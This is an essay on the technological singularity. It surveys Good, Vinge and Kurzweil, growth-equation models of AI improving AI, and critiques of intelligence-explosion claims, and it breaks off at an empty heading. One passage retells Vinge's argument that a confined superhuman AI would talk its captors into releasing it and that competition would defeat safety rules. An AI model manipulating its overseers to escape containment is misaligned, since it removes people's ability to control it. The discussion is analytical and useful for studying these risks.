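# The technological singularity and the case for building transformative AI quickly

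## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than people, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee or control. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, traced the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Von Neumann said that ever faster progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge read this as a remark about ordinary technical progress rather than machines more intelligent than their makers.

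The word has since gained at least three meanings. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would start a runaway series of ever better machines. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, argued in 1983 and again in 1993 that people cannot foresee what happens once something smarter than they are drives events. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, argued in books published in 1999 and 2005 and in a 2001 essay that technology speeds up its own progress and always has. Good's claim is about what would happen if such a machine were built, Vinge's is about the limits of human knowledge, and Kurzweil's extends a historical trend into the future, so evidence for one may not support the others.

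### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can, and its successors would do so better still. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", as Good called it, machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

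Writers today usually call Good's ultraintelligent machine a *superintelligence*, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The loop in his argument is now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. *Intelligence explosion* still means what Good meant by it, very rapid growth in AI ability caused by that loop. His argument explains how one very capable machine leads to a better one, but it doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each round takes. His premises are also consistent with improvements that shrink each time.

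In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) proposed that engineers start the loop by building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At this stage, Good expected "an explosive development in science". His argument depends heavily on the assumption that matching the baby Newton's latent intelligence would be only slightly more expensive than matching an ordinary baby's.

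Good made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage in 1993. Kurzweil (2005) quoted the same passage in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, but ended the quotation just before the condition.

That clause is an early statement of the problem of *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is an odd one, because Good's machine has to tell people how to control it, and they would have to trust its advice before they had any means of enforcing it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, recorded that Good had described the explosion together with the need for human-friendly goals as early as 1959, and that in 1951 Alan Turing already expected machines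 to take control at some stage.

Yet Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. People who want to build quickly and people who fear losing control can both quote him accurately.

### Vinge's limit on prediction

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints part of a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He used it in print the next year, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, because people would be unable to see into it. Writing partly as a novelist, he complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

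The 1993 essay, written for a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored, is the fuller statement. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name *intelligence amplification* and thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, and he passed on a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". A singularity in Vinge's sense therefore does not require AI, although nearly everyone who now debates the subject has AI in mind.

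He used an analogy to explain why he expected a break with the past. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which can test a change only in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence and thought the kind based on speed alone was less interesting. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that most speculation had gone beyond it. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from us in kind, as we differ from dogs. Prediction would then fail, because at the singularity "our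 models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Later in the same essay, Vinge described minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves and exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech. He would have had no basis for this description if nothing at all could be known about the world after the singularity. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that forecasts modeled on human minds stop being reliable once minds of another kind do the inventing.

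Vinge also discussed safety, which he thought Good had not addressed. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining a superhuman machine and examining its output before using it. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The alternative was to build rules into the machine. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted machine, and that competition among humans would favour the unrestricted one. He thought competition would also defeat laws against the technology, since a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

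Vinge counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes. Later writers call this an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But Vinge wrote that because humans start the process, they have some freedom to set its initial conditions, even if nobody knows which choices are right. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen, because hardware progress could level off first if brains turned out to be far more powerful computers than most people believed.

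### Kurzweil's accelerating change

Good and Vinge both start from the creation of something smarter than people, while Kurzweil starts from a trend of accelerating progress. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself begins to grow. Kurzweil counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. In his account, progress from any single method eventually levels off, forming an S-shaped curve, but a new method then takes over and the overall exponential growth continues.

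Kurzweil's main example was computing. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth stage in the accelerating growth of computing power, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the acceleration to continue without it.

He estimated that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. A smooth curve gives closer to 15,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

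The name "singularity" is misleading here, because none of these numbers is infinite. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. Kurzweil's illustration was y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. If x is the number of years left before some date, then y is 0.1 ten years before the date, 1 a year before, 365 a day before, and more than 31 million a second before. On the date itself, y has no value. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called *singular growth*.

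Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the quantity remains finite on every date, however large it becomes. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially, remains finite too. Whether self-improving AI could follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the growth equations, and Kurzweil did not rest his case on it. He granted in the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of anything measurable, and he estimated that the universe could support only about 10^90 calculations per second. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he agreed with a critic that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, and called discussions of infinity "not relevant".

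Kurzweil used the term to mean a stretch of the curve of technological progress so steep that it looks vertical to an unenhanced human. He forecast that most people would be enhanced by then. Good expected machines to leave human intelligence behind, whereas Kurzweil expected humans to merge with their technology and advance with it.

Kurzweil also shows that someone can consistently accept one meaning of the word and reject another. He believed in acceleration more firmly than almost anybody, but he came to reject Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the singularity. After finishing his first book in the 1980s, he had found it difficult to look beyond the arrival of machines smarter than people. By 2001, he held that humans can think abstractly well enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, much as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole without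 entering one, and he went on to make many such statements.

### Milestones and believers

People have since used the term even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is close to Kurzweil's sense of the term, whereas Good's would require machines that already design their successors better than people can.

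Two other terms name milestones that fall short of a singularity. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some writers set a higher bar. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* uses the term for a machine that performs any cognitive task at least as well as any human. Such a machine would match the best living person at everything, so it would already be most of the way to superintelligence. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this term refers to effects and AGI refers to abilities, either could exist without the other. A set of narrow systems might remake industry without any of them being general, and a general system that nobody was allowed to deploy would change little.

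The meaning of *singularitarian* has changed since 1991, when Mark Plus defined it as someone who believes the concept of a singularity. Plus was a member of the Extropians, a group who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life and intellect. By 2000, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, the word had come to mean someone who works to bring the singularity about. In 2005 Kurzweil used it more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. The activist meaning adds two judgements to the original belief: that the singularity would be good, and that human effort can improve it or bring it closer. Many people believe in the singularity without making these judgements, and some of them are frightened of it.

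In their review of the evidence, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) asked separately whether people are likely to create human-level AI before 2100, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and whether control would make the difference between enormous benefit and the loss of everything people value. A person could answer yes to all three and still not know whether to speed up or slow down. Whether the singularity will happen, whether anyone should hurry it, and whether anyone can steer it are therefore separate questions.

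## Could AI that improves AI make progress run away?

Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how soon it arrives. Later writers modeled the loop with equations to find out what those two quantities would have to be for progress to run away. In the standard model, a single exponent determines whether progress slows down, continues at a steady percentage rate, or reaches infinity on a particular date.

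### The growth equation

Let A be the ability of AI systems on some numerical scale, and suppose that AI does the research that raises A. The model is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which ability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much research speeds up as ability rises. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r.

If r equals 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, ability still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, growth is singular, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

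Suppose k is 1 a year, A starts at 1 and r is 1.2. Ability then rises by A^1.2 units a year, so a small gain dA takes dA/A^1.2 years. Adding up these times for every level from 1 to infinity gives 1/(r − 1) = 1/0.2 = 5 years. The doubling times add up to the same total, since the first doubling takes 0.647 years (nearly eight months) and each later one takes about 87% as long as the one before.

| Years elapsed | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
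|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

After one year, a rough measurement could hardly tell the three curves apart. After four years, the highest is 165 times the lowest.

Few people take the infinity literally, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, was not sure that anyone in the field does. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a good precedent for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord answers that a model can fail before its final date and still be the best description of a long period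 of growth, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve.

### Why the exponent might be above 1

Much recent work gets its value of r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. People who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling the staff less than doubles the output. If λ is 0.7, it multiplies output by 1.62. The parameter β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed staff can achieve drops by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0.5, it drops to 71% of what it was.

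With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress would be slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to population growth, which increased the number of people looking for ideas.

AI changes L. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A measure its efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing power delivers. If C is the computing power available for research, the AI workforce is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

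dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular whenever λ is greater than β. With the values above, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies output by 1.62, but ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by about 15% with every doubling, and efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

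In this model, A is the number of copies of an AI that the computers can run. Ord calls its growth a labour explosion, because the number of researchers explodes but the copies get no smarter. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that raises its intelligence, and presumably would. But nobody has yet modelled growth in intelligence with the same rigour, and a million copies of one competent researcher may not amount to a superintelligence.

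### An explosion in software alone

Many sceptics expect hardware to hold the loop back because chip factories take years to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if an AI system could do every task in AI research but the stock of chips never grew. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer could use the training computers to run many copies at once as researchers. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computers used to train a 2025 frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected millions within a few years. They also warned that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

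Their toy model shows how the loop could go either way. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress peters out. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, which adds up to less than 8 months in total, however many there are. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls runaway progress "foom" and progress that peters out "fizzle", terms the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also uses.

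Eth and Davidson summarize the balance with the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. They also call this r, which can be confusing because in Jones's terms it is λ/β, not the exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether there is an explosion. With the stock of chips fixed, their best guess for the returns was anywhere from about 0.5 to 2, which leaves open whether an explosion would happen.

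Progress could be fast for a while even if it were slowing down. If the returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the last. AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year, starting from systems that could already replace human AI researchers.

### How long each round takes

In the 8-month version of the toy model, the sixteenth doubling would take less than a day. Researchers would have to devise, test and deploy the improvements in that time, then repeat the process faster. The continuous equations obscure this difficulty. In practice the loop goes in rounds, because a better system can't start work on its successor until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, and showed that it determines whether growth can be singular.

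An early model makes the role of generation time easy to see. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would follow if AI supplied the labour behind Moore's law. In Ord's retelling, every doubling of chip speed makes the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter:

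2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings occur within 4 years. In later versions of the model (1999 and 2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity doesn't require the rounds to shrink this quickly. Suppose the machines in round n work n times as fast as those in the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 0.67 years, 0.5 years and so on. Their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the machines work n² times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 0.5 years, 0.22 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. Speed has to grow only slightly faster than linearly with n to produce a singularity.

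If no round in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. By year 4 there have been five doublings, so chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles four times a year, so growth is exponential and speed never becomes infinite. It reaches 512 times its starting value at year 5 and 8,192 times at year 6.

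Ord's theorem covers every case of this kind. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up to an infinite one. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never pass a fixed limit.

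A loop that fails one condition has no singularity, however well it meets the other. Ord compares a loop whose nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A with a loop whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. The first loop makes astronomical gains but has no singularity, because its times have no finite total. The second does have a singularity, because its times have a finite total and its gains, though they shrink towards zero, add up without limit.

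If rounds have some minimum length, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming singular. Suppose each round adds A² to ability A, a rule that would produce a singularity in the continuous equation. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after four rounds, but it remains finite after any number of rounds. Some continuous equations also give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. One is dA/dt = A × log A, which Kurzweil suggested in 2003 and which produces his "double" exponential. Such cases fall in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth in continuous models, but Ord argues that they become the ordinary case when rounds have a minimum length.

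He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A new way of printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite its own *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its tools, within seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly because scaffolding is such a small part of what makes a good researcher. Eth and Davidson think generation times could shrink further. If an advance makes training 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger system. If developers did this with every advance, training runs would keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. That may well be true of very rapid growth, but under their argument growth would be singular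 only if training runs kept shrinking indefinitely.

Ord therefore sketches four phases of progress. It starts out exponential at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off at some ceiling. In the second phase, the growth rate might climb from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. Much of the economics-inspired work would class this as singular growth, but if the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would still be finite at every date.

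None of this makes rapid growth safe, as Ord says explicitly. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year and face most of the dangers of having no time to react. In the example with the three-month floor, chips become 16 times as fast each year, which regulators would struggle to keep up with even though the curve has no asymptote.

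### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The equations show which conditions would produce an explosion, and philosophers have argued over whether we have any reason to expect those conditions to hold. In 2010 David Chalmers proposed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. By Chalmers's principle, it is at least 10% better at designing machines, so it can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After 73 rounds, intelligence has grown at least a thousandfold.

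Chalmers's principle concerns the size of each gain and leaves open how long each round takes. Seventy-three rounds would take 73 years at one a year and less than a year and a half at one a week. Thorstad mentions the timing condition in passing but directs his criticism at the principle itself. Chalmers supported it mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an ordinary person. He took their design abilities to be fairly close, yet only Turing came up with the computer. Thorstad replies that a single case from the early days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made, cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the case is more about design skill than intelligence.

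These are good objections. The best reply comes from Ord's analysis, which holds that returns over a limited period can't confirm or exclude a singularity, because weak returns can be followed by strong ones. This reasoning takes away Chalmers's evidence, but it also means sceptics can't settle the matter by pointing to past slowdowns. Thorstad would answer that the claim is extraordinary, so the burden of proof falls on those who make it. His own case against a singularity rests on four obstacles to growth.

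**Harder ideas.** Thorstad argues that AI researchers would become less productive over time, as human researchers have, because the problems themselves get harder. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on it.

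Jones's model already includes this decline as β, though, and the question is whether it outweighs the growth of the workforce. Moore's law allows a rough calculation. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded roughly five doublings of transistors. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, as the number of AI researchers might, progress would have sped up. But this calculation is about hardware, which also needed a great deal of capital, and five doublings of transistors may be worth much less than five doublings of research ability. Thorstad could also reply that even a mild decline becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds, and that β could rise as the best ideas run out.

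The same figures bear on Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing the effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls *recalcitrance*. If effort rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get singular growth, he assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, which amounts to setting r at 2. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was nowhere near constant. The historical premise is clearly wrong, but correcting it changes r only slightly. If λ is 1, the eighteenfold rise implies a β of about 0.2, so r falls from 2 to about 1.8. The more damaging part of the objection is that Bostrom uses evidence about chips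 to support a conclusion about intelligence.

Bostrom gave other reasons to expect rapid gains, such as quick improvements to the first computer emulation of a human brain, or training on a much larger library. Thorstad thinks several of these could plausibly improve AI, but that they are inadequate evidence that it would keep improving through many rounds. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight into software might be enough. Thorstad thinks this does little more than restate the hope that an explosion is possible, and he seems right. Later defenders such as Eth and Davidson have a stronger position because they don't need Bostrom's assumption that research gets easier. In their model, progress can accelerate even as research gets steadily harder.

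**Bottlenecks.** If nine tenths of a process can go as fast as you like and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and it has force for as long as people remain necessary to some part of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general formula. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

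1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could achieve without AI. Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1, so that the tasks are *complements* and a shortage on one holds back the rest. If α is 0.9 and σ is close to 0, the limit is tenfold, as in Aghion's example. With σ at 0.5 it is a hundredfold, and if AI can do 99% of the tasks it becomes ten-thousandfold. The limit vanishes altogether when AI can do everything, which is the point from which Eth and Davidson start. So human bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt an explosion before full automation and a weak one afterwards. They say nothing about computing power, which automation doesn't create.

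**Physical limits.** Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing in more of them produces heat engineers struggle to remove, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Every growth process eventually meets such limits. The dispute is about how far above human ability they lie, and whether AI needs better chips to get that far. Eth and Davidson argue that human intelligence is unlikely to be near any ceiling, since humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. They also expect that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient. These are reasons to think AI could improve well beyond human level, but they don't show that systems built by present methods could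 do so. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the design of the first system and gaps in the available training data.

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects most readers to find absurd. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If this pattern holds generally, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

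Ord has a good answer for the games. Researchers measure strength at chess and Go on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a fixed opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in odds, and neither scale is a truer measure of ability. This answer doesn't cover weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, where the gains are linear on other scales, and it doesn't show which scale matters for designing AI. Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy only rises to 100%.

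Models like Jones's avoid part of the difficulty facing Chalmers's argument, because in them better software supplies more AI researchers without having to make any of them more intelligent. But these models also establish less, since they don't show that machines would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than us, which is the claim Thorstad disputes.

### Would scarce computing power stop it?

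The most specific version of the bottleneck objection is that the need to run experiments could limit progress. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers grows rapidly while the number of chips stays the same, so many researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this would matter. They model research effort as depending on computing power and intellectual labour, with elasticity σ between them. If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, so enough planning can replace missing experiments, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because labour counts only for its share of the research process. If σ is below 1, a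 fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since an unchanging team of human researchers would then set off an explosion too.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

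A second estimate from the same 27 observations assumes instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. Although each calculation got cheaper, the cost of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. This estimate put σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with the best models.

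The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they used another method. A value below 1 implies that limited computing power would stop an explosion.

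Eth and Davidson, who wrote a few months earlier, had expected AI researchers to find ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also design better experiments, catch bugs before each run and stop the run as soon as the result was clear.

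Whitfill and Wu's second model contains an answer to the first two of these points. Efficient software lets developers train more powerful models as well as run tests with less compute, so if experiments have to grow with the best models, the number that researchers can run doesn't change. Extrapolating from models a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-off gain, and the ceiling moves only if AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments. The case for a software-only explosion therefore depends heavily on whether small tests keep predicting what happens in large systems.

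Automated AI research also needs chips for more than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing power used to run the AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model as three separate inputs, and a shortage of any of them could weaken the loop. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among all three.

More of the same data is unlikely to resolve this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts disagree because they lack strong evidence, as studies so far have relied on flawed data and models. Whitfill and Wu take a similar view of their own work and plan to run randomised trials, which could directly measure how much research is held back when people have more help but no more computers.

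## Have the forecasts held up, and is AI speeding up its own progress?

Forecasters have put dates on the singularity since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended, but nobody did. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Vinge and Kurzweil could both still be right, so for now we must judge them by their other predictions and by what AI systems are doing today.

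### The population curve that ends in November 2026

Von Foerster's population curve is a rare case of a singular growth model that we can check against more than sixty years of later data. He published it in *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their formula for the world's population in year t was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. The curve was based on the idea that people cooperate. A larger population develops better technology, which keeps more people alive, so the growth rate rises with the population. This corresponds to an exponent r of about 2 in the growth equation.

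| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The formula stayed within 15% of the true figure for forty years, which is better than most forecasts. But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, and it is now below 1%. Under the formula, it would have reached 2.7% by 1990 and more than 15% by 2020.

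The formula failed because better technology stopped producing larger families. As more children survived and more women had schooling and contraception, parents chose to have fewer children, and births per woman fell from about five to a little over two. The curve was bound to fail eventually because it ignored how long children take to become parents. By 2020, it implied that the population would double in about three years.

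The population stayed close to the curve for about three decades after its growth rate began to fall. In the same way, a curve that closely fits past AI progress is weak evidence that the process behind that progress is still working.

### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made more dated predictions than almost anyone else in this debate, and his measured accuracy depends on who scores them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, deciding for himself what each one had meant. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and he counted the first two groups as correct to get a score of 86%.

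In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Volunteers graded them on a five-step scale from true to false, and rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's forecasts for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

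The volunteers were not experts, but they had no reputation to protect. Some of the disagreement probably comes from wording, since a marker who asks whether a technology existed in 2009 will count more predictions as correct than one who asks whether it was in common use. Kurzweil's lower accuracy over twenty years than over ten is harder to dismiss, and his dates of 2029 and 2045 are further ahead still. Even so, 2029 seemed eccentric when he proposed it, and several forecasters now expect comparable systems sooner.

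### What the public measurements show

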